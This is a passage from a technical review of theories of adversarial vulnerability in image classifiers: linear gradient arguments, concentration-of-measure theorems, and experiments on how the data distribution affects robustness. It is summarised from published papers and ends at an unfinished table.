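The gradient of the loss is a weighted combination of the gradients of the scores, so it scales in the same way.

The result depends on how the budget scales with image size. At a fixed L-infinity budget, the damage grows as $\sqrt{n}$, but at a fixed L2 length it doesn't grow. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues say that vulnerability increases under every such measure, but they let the L2 budget grow as $\sqrt{n}$, which keeps the change per value constant.

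Average pooling, which replaces a block of neighbouring values by their mean, is an exception. Its weights are fixed at $1/a$ for a block of $a$ values, much smaller than the usual random weights of about $1/\sqrt{a}$, which reduces the gradient. In tests on CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling were more robust after training than those with other ways of shrinking the image, though less so than the theory predicted. The theorem also doesn't cover residual networks such as ResNet-50, whose shortcut connections break its assumption about the weights.

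The loss gradient can grow without the decision boundary getting closer, because multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the loss and its gradient but leaves every classification the same. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by comparing the gradient with the clean score. In its random networks, the score has a size of about 1 with high probability, and a single gradient step with an L2 length of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the image's length, where $n$ is the input dimension, is enough to change the score's sign. This is on the order of 4% of the image's length at MNIST's dimension and 0.3% at ImageNet's. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for a wider range of two-layer networks, in which the relative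 length of the step goes to zero as the input dimension and network width grow.

### Networks after training

Tanay and Griffin's objection does not apply to random networks, but they cannot classify anything. Training gives the weights a systematic relation to the images, so the clean score may grow with $n$ again.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient size is still related to vulnerability after training. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several defences at various strengths, then attacked them with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. Networks with similar average gradient norms were about equally vulnerable, whichever defence was used. The $\sqrt{n}$ growth also persisted after ordinary training on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, but it weakened under strong adversarial training.

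Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) argue in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* that the growth comes from how researchers train the networks. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using each training batch's mean and variance. Galloway and colleagues think it confounded the earlier experiments, and they tried replacing it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They trained small fully connected networks on enlarged MNIST digits, then ran an L-infinity attack with the same budget at every size. The table gives accuracy under attack.

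| Training | 28 × 28 | 56 × 56 | 84 × 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| batch normalisation | 22.9% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| neither | 66.7% | 53.2% | 47.6% |
| weight decay | not reported | 87.9% | 87.9% |

With weight decay, robust accuracy was the same at both enlarged sizes, though clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Galloway and colleagues conclude that there is no inherent relationship between vulnerability and input dimension. Their conclusion is convincing for enlarged digits. If enlarging an image turns each pixel into four copies, a linear classifier can divide each weight by four and give exactly the same scores, with the same $\|w\|_1$ and so the same $\epsilon^*$. Training doesn't have to find that solution, but weight decay makes it more likely. The experiment doesn't show whether weight decay would also work on photographs, where a higher resolution adds real detail.

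Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity distances don't follow the $\sqrt{n}$ rule closely either. From MNIST to CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{n}$ doubles but the distance falls by a factor of 14. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, $\sqrt{n}$ grows about ninefold but the distance falls only by a factor of 2.3, or perhaps somewhat more without 8-bit rounding. So something other than $n$ must account for most of the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10.

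Trained networks are also not strictly linear around an image. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its fast gradient sign version lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Its conclusion that this falsifies the main assumption of the linear explanation seems too strong. A path can cross many regions without its slope changing much, and the close link between gradient norms and vulnerability suggests that a linear approximation is often good enough for small perturbations.

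### Attacks confined to part of the input

If small changes add up, an attacker who controls fewer values should need a larger budget, by an amount that the linear model predicts. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) tested this by confining gradient attacks to a random subspace $V$ of the input space. In most of the experiments, the attack could change only a randomly chosen set of input values, so $\dim V$ is the number of values in that set. On colour images, each of a pixel's three colour values counts separately.

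They attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which had clean accuracies of about 99%, 92% and 73%. They tried 32 budgets and 32 subspace dimensions for each of the first two, and eight of each for ImageNet. They drew a new subspace for every image and ran projected gradient descent for 16 steps. Some standard step sizes were too small for the attack to use its whole budget, which would have distorted the comparison. They therefore chose the step size based on the budget and, for L-infinity attacks, the subspace dimension. They also counted images that the network already misclassified as successes, so the success rate on ImageNet starts at about 27% with no perturbation.

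For L2 and L-infinity budgets, the success rate depended almost entirely on the single quantity

$$\epsilon \left(\frac{\dim V}{n}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

where $p$ is the number in the name of the measure. For L-infinity, $q = 1$, and for L2, $q = 2$. When Godfrey and colleagues plotted success against this quantity, the curves for different subspace dimensions nearly coincided on all three datasets. They judged the fit from the plots and gave no statistic for it.

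The formula follows from the linear model. Within the subspace, the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary has size $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w_V\|_q$, where $w_V$ contains only the weights of the values the attacker controls. The norm $\|w_V\|_q$ is the $q$-th root of a sum, in which each term is the absolute value of one of these weights raised to the power $q$. A random tenth of the weights contributes on average a tenth of the sum over all weights, so the norm shrinks to about $(1/10)^{1/q}$ of its full value and the necessary budget grows by a factor of about $10^{1/q}$. For L2, *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) had already proved that the necessary budget grows as $\sqrt{n/\dim V}$.

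| Measure | $1/q$ | Budget needed with 10% of values | Budget needed with 1% of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| L2 | 1/2 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| L1 | 0 | unchanged | unchanged |

The pixel range limits how far an attack can concentrate its changes on fewer values. If an ImageNet attack succeeds by changing every value by 4/255, changing only a tenth of the values would require 40/255 each, which is possible. Changing only a hundredth would require 400/255 each, which is more than the full range from black to white.

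The law fails in the L1 row, where the budget limits the sum of all the changes. In a linear model, the best L1 attack uses its whole budget on the value with the largest weight. The attacker therefore needs $V$ to contain a value with a large weight, which is less likely when $V$ is small. In the MNIST experiment, the success curves nearly coincided when the attacker controlled a large share of the values, as the law predicts, but success fell when the share was small. Godfrey and colleagues tried another correction, based on the largest weight expected in a random sample from a normal distribution. By that estimate, an attacker who controls a tenth of MNIST's values needs a budget about 1.3 times larger. The correction worked fairly well for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for somewhat larger ones.

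The L1 attack may also have been weak. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell at the largest budgets, even though a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. A version that changed one value per step did no better and failed on ImageNet, perhaps because 16 steps can change at most 16 of the image's 150,528 values.

Godfrey and colleagues take their results as support for the linear explanation, and the L2 and L-infinity results do show that small changes add up as a linear model predicts. But the experiment doesn't establish their further suggestion, that attacking a $d$-dimensional subspace is effectively like attacking a whole image with $d$ values. When they restricted the attacker to a tenth of a photograph, the network still received the whole photograph, so the clean score stayed the same and only the attacker's total shrank. In an image with a tenth as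 many values, the clean score could shrink too, which is the objection Tanay and Griffin raised. The law depends on the share of values the attacker controls, which is 100% in an ordinary attack on either MNIST or ImageNet, so it can't predict which of the two is easier to attack. It does imply that an attacker limited to a fixed number of pixels has a harder task on a larger image.

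## Second explanation: in high dimensions most points lie near a boundary

The linear explanation depends on how neural networks respond to their inputs, but a second explanation, which several groups developed in 2018, applies to any classifier. It starts from concentration of measure, the geometric fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any region that covers at least half of the space. If images are points in such a space, almost every image lies close to the region that the classifier assigns to other classes, wherever the decision boundary is.

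### Spheres and cubes

Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere is close to its equator. The unit sphere in $n$ dimensions is the set of all points at distance 1 from the origin. The squared coordinates of any point on it add up to 1, so they average $1/n$, and a typical coordinate has a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. If one axis is vertical, a random point therefore typically lies about 0.58 above or below the equator on an ordinary globe, but only 0.036 at MNIST's dimension and 0.0026 at ImageNet's.

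Now take the southern half of the sphere and add every point within a distance $\epsilon$ of it, measured along the surface. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the enlarged region covers 55% of an ordinary globe. In $n$ dimensions, it covers a share of at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\, e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2},$$

which is 98.7% for $n = 784$. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, combine this bound with an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes grow least when enlarged. On the sphere, that shape is the half sphere. Any other region with half the surface, however jagged, covers at least as much after the same enlargement, so the shape of the decision boundary doesn't matter.

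Images with values between 0 and 1 fill a cube rather than a sphere. Suppose a classifier separates images with an average brightness above 0.5 from those below it. If every value is random and independent, an image's L2 distance from this boundary is typically about 0.29, whatever the dimension $n$. Two random images are about $\sqrt{n/6}$ apart, which is 11 at MNIST's dimension and 158 at ImageNet's. As $n$ grows, the boundary therefore gets closer only relative to the distance between images.

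### The concentric spheres experiment

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on artificial data. Each data point lies on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere. In $n = 500$ dimensions, they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points. It then classified 20 million new points without error.

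To find errors anyway, they ran projected gradient descent and moved the point back onto its own sphere after each step, so every adversarial example they found is a legitimate data point whose true class is certain. On the inner sphere, the mean L2 distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. At $n = 100$ the mean distance to an error was about 0.7. In the smaller dimensions they tried, they found no errors, though some may exist.

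Errors can be this rare and this close because of the geometry. Gilmer and colleagues prove that if a model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the mean distance from a random point to an error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. The distance is greatest when all the errors sit together in one round cap. Even then, a model with a 1% error rate has a mean distance of at most 0.10 at $n = 500$ and 0.01 at $n = 50{,}000$. To double the distance at $n = 500$, the model would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about 1.6 in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure an error rate, the distance was close to this limit.

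However, the theorem applies only to models that make errors, and a model can avoid errors on this dataset. One of the three designs squares its internal signals, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$, where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. It classifies every point correctly if all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between 0.59 and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a continuous supply of new points, all the coefficients fell in this range, and the network had no adversarial examples. This result contradicts Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who describe the experiment as showing that even an optimal classifier has adversarial examples.

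When the training set had only a million points, most of the coefficients were wrong, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point's length is spread across all 500 axes, so the coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. An attacker can shift the point towards the axes with the worst coefficients, so that the errors no longer cancel.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another nearly perfect solution, which needs only a modest amount of data. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. A classifier that links any two points closer than a threshold just above 1.41 therefore connects the points on the inner sphere and leaves those on the outer sphere isolated.

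Gilmer and colleagues also found that geometry doesn't force the same result on MNIST. Unlike a sphere, which extends equally in all directions, the digits vary far more in some directions than in others. By cutting across the direction of greatest variation, they constructed a hypothetical error region that contains 1% of the digits and is on average 6.59 away from a digit. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the mean distance was only 1.3, so a model could make as many errors and still be much more robust.

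### What the inevitability theorems assume

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extend the argument from spheres to any concentrated distribution, meaning one where nearly all the data lie close to any region that holds half the probability. The classifier can be of any kind but must make some errors. The proof enlarges the region of errors twice:

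1. Enlarge it by a distance $b_1$. It now holds more than half of the probability. If it didn't, the data outside would hold at least half, so nearly all the data, including some of the errors, would lie within $b_1$ of them. But every point that close to an error is already inside the enlarged region.
2. Enlarge it again by $b_2$. Because it already holds half of the probability, it now holds nearly all of it.

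The theorem covers, for example, inputs whose $n$ values are all independent. If a classifier gets 1% of such inputs wrong, an attacker can turn 99% of inputs into errors by changing at most 85 values in each at MNIST's dimension, or 1,178 at ImageNet's. This limit grows as $\sqrt{n}$, so the share of values changed falls from 11% to 0.8%. But neighbouring pixels in real images are usually similar, so their values aren't independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether image data are concentrated.

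Their theorem shows that adversarial examples exist, but not that an attacker can find them. For independent values, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives an attack that finds them in time polynomial in $n$, provided the classifier's error rate isn't negligible.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, don't need the classifier to make errors. They assume instead that a generative model produces the images from a latent vector of $d$ random numbers, each with a normal distribution. The model has to be smooth, so that moving the latent vector by a distance $t$ changes the image by at most $Lt$ for some constant $L$. If no class contains more than half of the images, the share of images with an adversarial perturbation of length $\eta$ or less is at least

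$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\, e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

For $\eta = 2L$, this is 83%. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their typical length is about $\sqrt{d}$, which makes the perturbation about $2L/\sqrt{d}$ of the image's length. The formula doesn't include the number of pixels, so a high-resolution image that depends on only 100 latent numbers gets no stronger guarantee than a small image that depends on the same number.

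The number of classes has only a small effect. Going from 10 to 1,000 equally common classes lowers Fawzi and colleagues' limit on the average perturbation by about a quarter.

To compare the theorem with real networks, they trained generators with $d = 100$. For CIFAR-10, the theorem implies that a quarter of images have an adversarial perturbation no longer than 10% of the image's length. Perturbations of only about 0.02% fooled the ordinary networks they attacked, and 0.2% fooled an adversarially trained one. For SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the theorem's limit was 36%, and perturbations of 0.4% to 1.4% fooled the networks. Part of this gap may come from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness. When they measured distance in the latent space, where smoothness doesn't affect the limit, the limit for SVHN was 1.6%, and perturbations of 0.6% to 0.7% fooled the networks.

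The theorem applies to every classifier, so it would also apply to human vision. Fawzi and colleagues suggest that if small changes can't fool people, no smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent vector can describe natural images.

Shafahi and colleagues treat images as points in the unit cube and require each class's probability density to have a maximum value, $U$. A class that fills the whole cube evenly has $U = 1$, and a class confined to a volume $V$ has a $U$ of at least $1/V$. The classifier must assign no more than half of the cube to the class in question, but it may be perfect, and the images need not come from a generator.

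| Theorem | Assumption about the data | Assumption about the classifier | Perturbation that is enough for most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | evenly distributed on a sphere | makes some errors | proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the radius |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | any concentrated distribution | makes some errors | often proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the typical length |
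| Fawzi and colleagues | smooth function of $d$ normal variables | no class has over half of the images | about $2L/\sqrt{d}$ of the image's length |
| Shafahi and colleagues | peak density $U$ in the unit cube | the class gets at most half of the cube | L2 length of about 1 if $U$ is small |

### The bound on the cube

Shafahi and colleagues' proof is short. Take a class that gets at most half of the cube. The rest of the cube, where the classifier gives a different answer, covers at least half. By an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, the points within an L2 distance $\epsilon$ of that region cover at least $1 - e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}/(2\pi\epsilon)$ of the volume. The safe points, which the classifier gets right and the attacker can't reach, have to fit into what is left. Since the density of the class is never above $U$, the probability that a random image of the class is safe is at most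 $U$ times that remaining volume. The image is therefore misclassified or has an adversarial example within $\epsilon$ with a probability of at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

The published theorem has $2\pi$ in the exponent instead of $\pi$. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identify this as a typo and take the correct form from the proof.

With $U = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the probability is $1 - 0.0432/6.283$, or about 99.3%. This holds in every dimension, because $n$ doesn't appear in the formula. A perturbation with an L2 length of 1, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by 0.036 on MNIST, about nine steps on an 8-bit scale. On ImageNet it changes each value by 0.0026, less than one step. So for equal $U$, the theorem predicts that the MSE needed falls as images get larger, but the L2 length needed does not.

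No real classification task has $U = 1$, because a density that never exceeds 1 must equal 1 everywhere in the cube, and two such classes would be identical. But moderate values of $U$ make little difference. If ten classes divide the cube equally and each fills its share evenly, $U$ is 10, and a length of 1 still gives 93%. With 1,000 classes, $U$ is 1,000, and a length of 1.74 is enough for 99.3%.

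The theorem gives the same formula for L-infinity, with $\epsilon$ as the L-infinity budget, but the guarantee is much weaker. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the lower bound on the probability of success is negative even for $U = 1$, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues note that some regions of the cube grow almost as slowly as the formula allows, so a better proof couldn't strengthen it much in general. For L0, a separate theorem with $U = 1$ guarantees success on 99% of images when the attacker can change 65 values on MNIST or 894 on ImageNet.

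Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the L2 result to targeted attacks. If the target class covers at least a share $V_0$ of the cube, reaching it takes an extra L2 length of about $\sqrt{\ln(1/V_0)/\pi}$. In any dimension, this is 0.86 for a tenth of the cube and 1.48 for a thousandth. If the change per value stays fixed as $n$ grows, the untargeted length grows as $\sqrt{n}$, and the extra length for a targeted attack becomes negligible by comparison. This theorem also requires $U$ to stay bounded.

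### When a class occupies a tiny volume

The guarantee fails if $U$ grows exponentially with $n$. Suppose a class fits into a volume of $e^{-\lambda n}$, where $\lambda$ is the decay rate. Its peak density is then at least $e^{\lambda n}$. Writing $\gamma$ for the MSE, so that $\epsilon^2 = n\gamma$, the bound is at best

$$1 - \frac{e^{-n(\pi\gamma - \lambda)}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}.$$

For large $n$, this is positive only if $\gamma$ is above about $\lambda/\pi$. Below that level, more dimensions make the bound worse.

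Shafahi and colleagues recognise the problem and show that when MNIST digits are enlarged by copying pixels, $U$ grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of dimension. They conclude that the data matter more than $n$. They also discuss images that lie on a low-dimensional surface, where $U$ is infinite, and propose adding a little random noise to give the class some volume. But $U$ may still be enormous. Noise of up to 0.05 in either direction turns a single image into a cube with sides of 0.1, which has a density of $10^n$.

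In *Adversarial examples might be avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked when a robust classifier can exist. According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, they call a class localised if nearly all its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with $n$, and they show that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, at a rate that depends on the perturbation the classifier has to withstand. Localisation alone isn't enough, because two tiny classes may lie right next to each other. If the classes are also sufficiently separated, a robust classifier does exist.

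### Measuring the volume of image classes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested for localisation in three datasets: VegSeed (photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes), Food-30 (photographs of 30 kinds of food) and ResynthDB (images from ten AI image generators, with one class per generator). They resized the images to between 32 and 96 pixels a side. For each class, they found the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the images vary most, second most and so on. They then calculated $\lambda$ from the volume of the smallest box that was aligned with those directions and contained every image.

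The box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions. At 96 by 96 pixels in colour, the number of dimensions $n$ is 27,648. A VegSeed class has only 300 photographs, so these were flipped, rotated, cropped, filtered and compressed to make at least 30,000 images per class. The table gives the average decay rate for a class, with the rate for a box around the whole dataset in brackets. The last column is $\lambda/\pi$ for the average VegSeed class, roughly the MSE above which the bound becomes positive.

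| Image side (pixels) | $n$ | VegSeed | Food-30 | ResynthDB | MSE threshold, VegSeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 0.80 (0.43) | 0.82 (0.65) | 1.28 (1.17) | 0.25 |
| 48 | 6,912 | 1.34 (0.90) | 1.17 (0.96) | 1.66 (1.53) | 0.43 |
| 64 | 12,288 | 1.82 (1.35) | 1.53 (1.26) | 2.02 (1.87) | 0.58 |
| 96 | 27,648 | 2.91 (2.31) | 2.27 (1.86) | 2.70 (2.46) | 0.93 |

Even the lowest threshold is far above the MSE of any real attack. Turning a picture uniformly grey never takes an MSE above 0.25, and the attacks in the same study typically needed between 0.000001 and 0.0001. For the average VegSeed class at 32 by 32 pixels, at an MSE of 0.0001, the lower bound on the probability is a negative number with more than a thousand digits.

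The rates are rough. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues present the altered copies as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of each class. Copies of 300 photographs can't show how much a new photograph would differ from those 300, so the boxes may be too small. The number of images per class also stayed near 30,000 while $n$ rose to 27,648. When a sample is barely larger than the number of dimensions, the class's narrowest directions look narrower than they are, which probably accounts for some of the increase in $\lambda$ with resolution.

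Other errors go the opposite way. A class may fill only a small, curved part of its box, which would make its volume smaller than estimated. The calculation also assumes that the class is evenly distributed within the box, which gives the lowest possible $U$ and the most favourable bound. Sampling problems would have to be extreme to make the bound useful. At 32 by 32 pixels and an MSE of 0.0001, the bound requires a decay rate below about 0.001, and the measured rates are hundreds of times higher.

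Much of the localisation has little to do with the classes. In ResynthDB at 32 by 32 pixels, the whole dataset has a rate of 1.17, compared with 1.28 for an average class. Images of every kind occupy a tiny part of the cube, probably because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The boxes don't measure how well the classes are separated, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider measuring that generally intractable for real images. So the measurements don't show that a robust classifier exists for these datasets.

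The theorems remain valid, but the measured images lack the bounded density that Shafahi and colleagues' guarantee requires. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend this conclusion to concentration-based theorems in general, which their evidence doesn't support. Suppose two classes divide a cube with sides of 0.45 equally between them. Each class is about as localised as an average VegSeed class at 32 by 32 pixels, and the bound for the full cube is just as uninformative. Yet this is the original problem scaled down by a factor of 0.45, so every classifier is still vulnerable, to perturbations 0.45 times as long. Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem covers this case because it depends on how the data are distributed relative to one another, not on how much of the cube they fill. Box volumes can't show whether real images are concentrated in that sense.

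## Third explanation: the data and the trained network matter more than the pixel count

The geometric theorems rest on assumptions about the data that real images may not meet. Several groups argue that the data, and what a network learns from them, account for most of the gap between MNIST and the colour datasets. On this view, $n$ is a proxy for properties such as how pixel values are distributed and how distinct the classes are.

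### Nearly binary pixels

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that in an average MNIST digit, over 80% of pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A classifier can exploit this by first rounding every pixel to 0 or 1. The table shows four pixels that an attacker moves by 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, towards the opposite colour.

| Original value | Value after the attack | Original, rounded | Attacked, rounded |
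|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 undoes any change smaller than 0.5 to a pixel that starts at exactly 0 or 1. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3, they can flip only the grey pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8, which make up about 47 of the 784 pixels in an average digit.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* describes a test of this on a network with no adversarial training. With rounded inputs, the network's error was at most 11.4% under an iterated fast gradient sign attack at a budget of 0.3, similar to the error of the robust model of Mądry and colleagues. A better attack might raise the error, because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and can mislead a gradient attack. But no attack within the budget can flip more than those few grey pixels.

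Adversarial training produces much the same defence. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST network had learned thresholding filters, which output zero for any pixel below a certain brightness. Small changes to dark pixels therefore have no effect. They also tried building this and other features of the network into one by hand, without adversarial training, but the result was not robust. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) reports that the leading MNIST defence of the time did not perform much better than simple rounding, and remained highly vulnerable to L2 and L0 attacks.

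Rounding helps only against many small changes. Raising a black pixel to 0.51 makes it round to white, so rounding doesn't stop an attacker who may change a few pixels a lot. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, rotating each digit by 20 degrees before the attack reduced the accuracy of both the rounding model and Mądry and colleagues' model to 65%, although without an attack they misclassified fewer than 5% of rotated digits. Flipping five random pixels as well reduced it to under 50%. Rounding can also make a model ignore changes that matter, since a grey stroke of 0.45 is easy to see but rounds to black. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows altered digits that people read as a different number but that round to the same image as the originals, so the model confidently keeps the old label.

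The trick doesn't work on photographs, which have many pixel values near the middle of the range. A pixel at 0.49 rounds to 0, but a change of 0.02 makes it round to 1, so rounding magnifies the perturbation fiftyfold. Rounding also removes shading, so a cat with a brightness of 0.6 in front of a wall at 0.9 becomes white on white.

Near-binary pixels can therefore explain why a specially trained MNIST network resists changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They explain less about ordinary networks, which don't round their inputs. Carlini and Wagner fooled an ordinary network with an average L-infinity change of 0.13, which rounding would have undone for most pixels.

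### Changing the data at a fixed size

If the distribution of pixel values matters, changing it should change robustness even when $n$ stays the same. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, tested this by making MNIST less binary and CIFAR-10 more binary. They blurred the edges of the digits, and they pushed each CIFAR-10 value $x$ towards 0 or 1 with the formula

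$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p} + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A saturation level of $p = 2$ leaves the image unchanged, while $p = 16$ changes pixel values of 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.09 and 0.91. They then trained new networks on each version of the data and attacked them using images from that version. They also compared Fashion-MNIST with a version that keeps only the outlines of the clothes. The table gives results for adversarially trained networks.

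| Images | $n$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 3,072 | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, saturated at $p = 16$ | 3,072 | 80.0% | 79.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, original | 784 | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, outlines only | 784 | 87.2% | 86.6% |

Saturating the CIFAR-10 images nearly doubled robust accuracy. Blurring the MNIST digits lowered it, though ordinary networks classified the clean blurred digits about as well as the originals. Because Ding and colleagues altered the images and retrained the networks, these results are experimental evidence that the data affect robustness. Neither alteration changed the pixel count $n$, so $n$ can't explain the differences.

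It is less clear which property of the data is responsible. Saturation increases contrast, so two pixels that were 0.2 apart end up 0.82 apart while the attack's budget stays at 8/255. Pan and Zufelt also found that contrast affects robustness. To test whether the distance between classes explains the effect, Ding and colleagues shrank the pixel range of MNIST until its classes were as far apart as those of the blurred digits. At the same distance, 98.5% of the network's predictions survived the attack on fully black-and-white digits, 94.9% on ordinary digits and 89.6% on the most blurred ones, so distance can't be the whole explanation. They also considered that a pixel at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which leaves the attacker less room, but the differences in robustness remained when they let the attack go outside the range from 0 to 1.

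Ding and colleagues also describe two artificial problems in which the images are random noise, with every value spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one, the class depends on whether the first value is above 0.5. In the other, it depends on the average of all values, as in the earlier example of random images in a cube. A perfect classifier exists for both, but under an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$, an attacker can change its answer on a share

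$$2\epsilon \quad \text{(first value)}, \qquad \text{at least } 1 - \frac{1}{4n\epsilon^2} \quad \text{(average)}.$$

With CIFAR-10's dimension and budget, the share is 6% for the first value and at least 92% for the average. As $n$ grows, the share for the average approaches 100%, while the share for the first value doesn't change. Dimension can therefore matter a great deal, but how much depends on whether one value or many small contributions determine the class.

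Li, Fan and colleagues, in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, varied the classes instead of the pixel values. They trained a ResNet-50 on three datasets with the same image size, 11 classes and 1,000 training images per class:

- The style classes are the same photographs edited in different ways, so two images in one class often differ more than two images in different classes.
- The content classes are ordinary ImageNet categories.
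- The band classes are random noise in 11 separate ranges of brightness, so images in one class are closer together than images in different classes.

Under the fast gradient sign method, the style network was the least robust and the band network the most. Robustness rose with the ratio of the distance between classes to the distance within them, and it fell when Li and colleagues made the brightness bands overlap. In a separate MNIST test, networks trained on fewer digit classes were more robust, even with the total number of training images held constant. However, the three datasets differ in more than the distance ratio, since the noise images contain no objects.

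### Digits and objects at the same size

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, compared MNIST with CIFAR-10 at the same image size. They enlarged the digits to 32 by 32 pixels and copied the grey values into three colour channels, so both datasets had $n = 3{,}072$. They trained three networks on each dataset: LeNet (a small convolutional network), ResNet-50, and a fully connected network with one hidden layer. They trained each network 20 times per dataset, with the same settings and initial random weights for both datasets.

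They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method at eight budgets up to 0.3. Their measure of robustness, $R$, is the average accuracy over this range divided by the clean accuracy:

$$R = \frac{1}{0.3\, f(0)} \int_0^{0.3} f(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon,$$

where $f(\epsilon)$ is the accuracy at budget $\epsilon$. A network that the attack never affects has $R = 1$. Dividing by $f(0)$ stops a network from looking robust merely because it was more accurate to begin with.

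To separate the effect of the images from the effect of the task, they also blended each digit with a CIFAR-10 picture in equal parts. They trained some networks to name the digit in the blended images and others to name the object.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Blended images, digit task | Blended images, object task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
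| Fully connected | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

At equal $n$, $R$ was still four to nine times as high for MNIST as for CIFAR-10. On the blended images, where the pixels were the same and only the labels differed, $R$ was about three to seven times as high for digits as for objects. The task therefore matters even when the images don't change. The images matter too, because digits were harder to protect when mixed with photographs. Part of this difference probably comes from contrast, since blending halves the digit's contrast.

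The size of the gap depends on the choice of budgets. The upper limit of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and only two of the eight budgets are below 8/255. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks can't withstand the perturbations in most of this range, so $R$ is a poor measure of how they behave under small ones. The one-step attack is also weak, though Kunhardt and colleagues considered it strong enough to compare undefended networks. Enlarging a digit also doesn't give it the detail of a photograph, so the images still contain different amounts of information when $n$ is equal.

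### Directions in which the data do not vary

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of independent directions in which its images vary. Moving a digit's stroke, thickening it or slanting it changes many pixels together, so the digits occupy a thin surface in the 784-dimensional pixel space. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) estimated the intrinsic dimension in three ways in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*. One method, local principal component analysis, counts the main directions of variation among neighbouring images. The other two infer the dimension from the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours.

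| Dataset | $n$ | Local principal components | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
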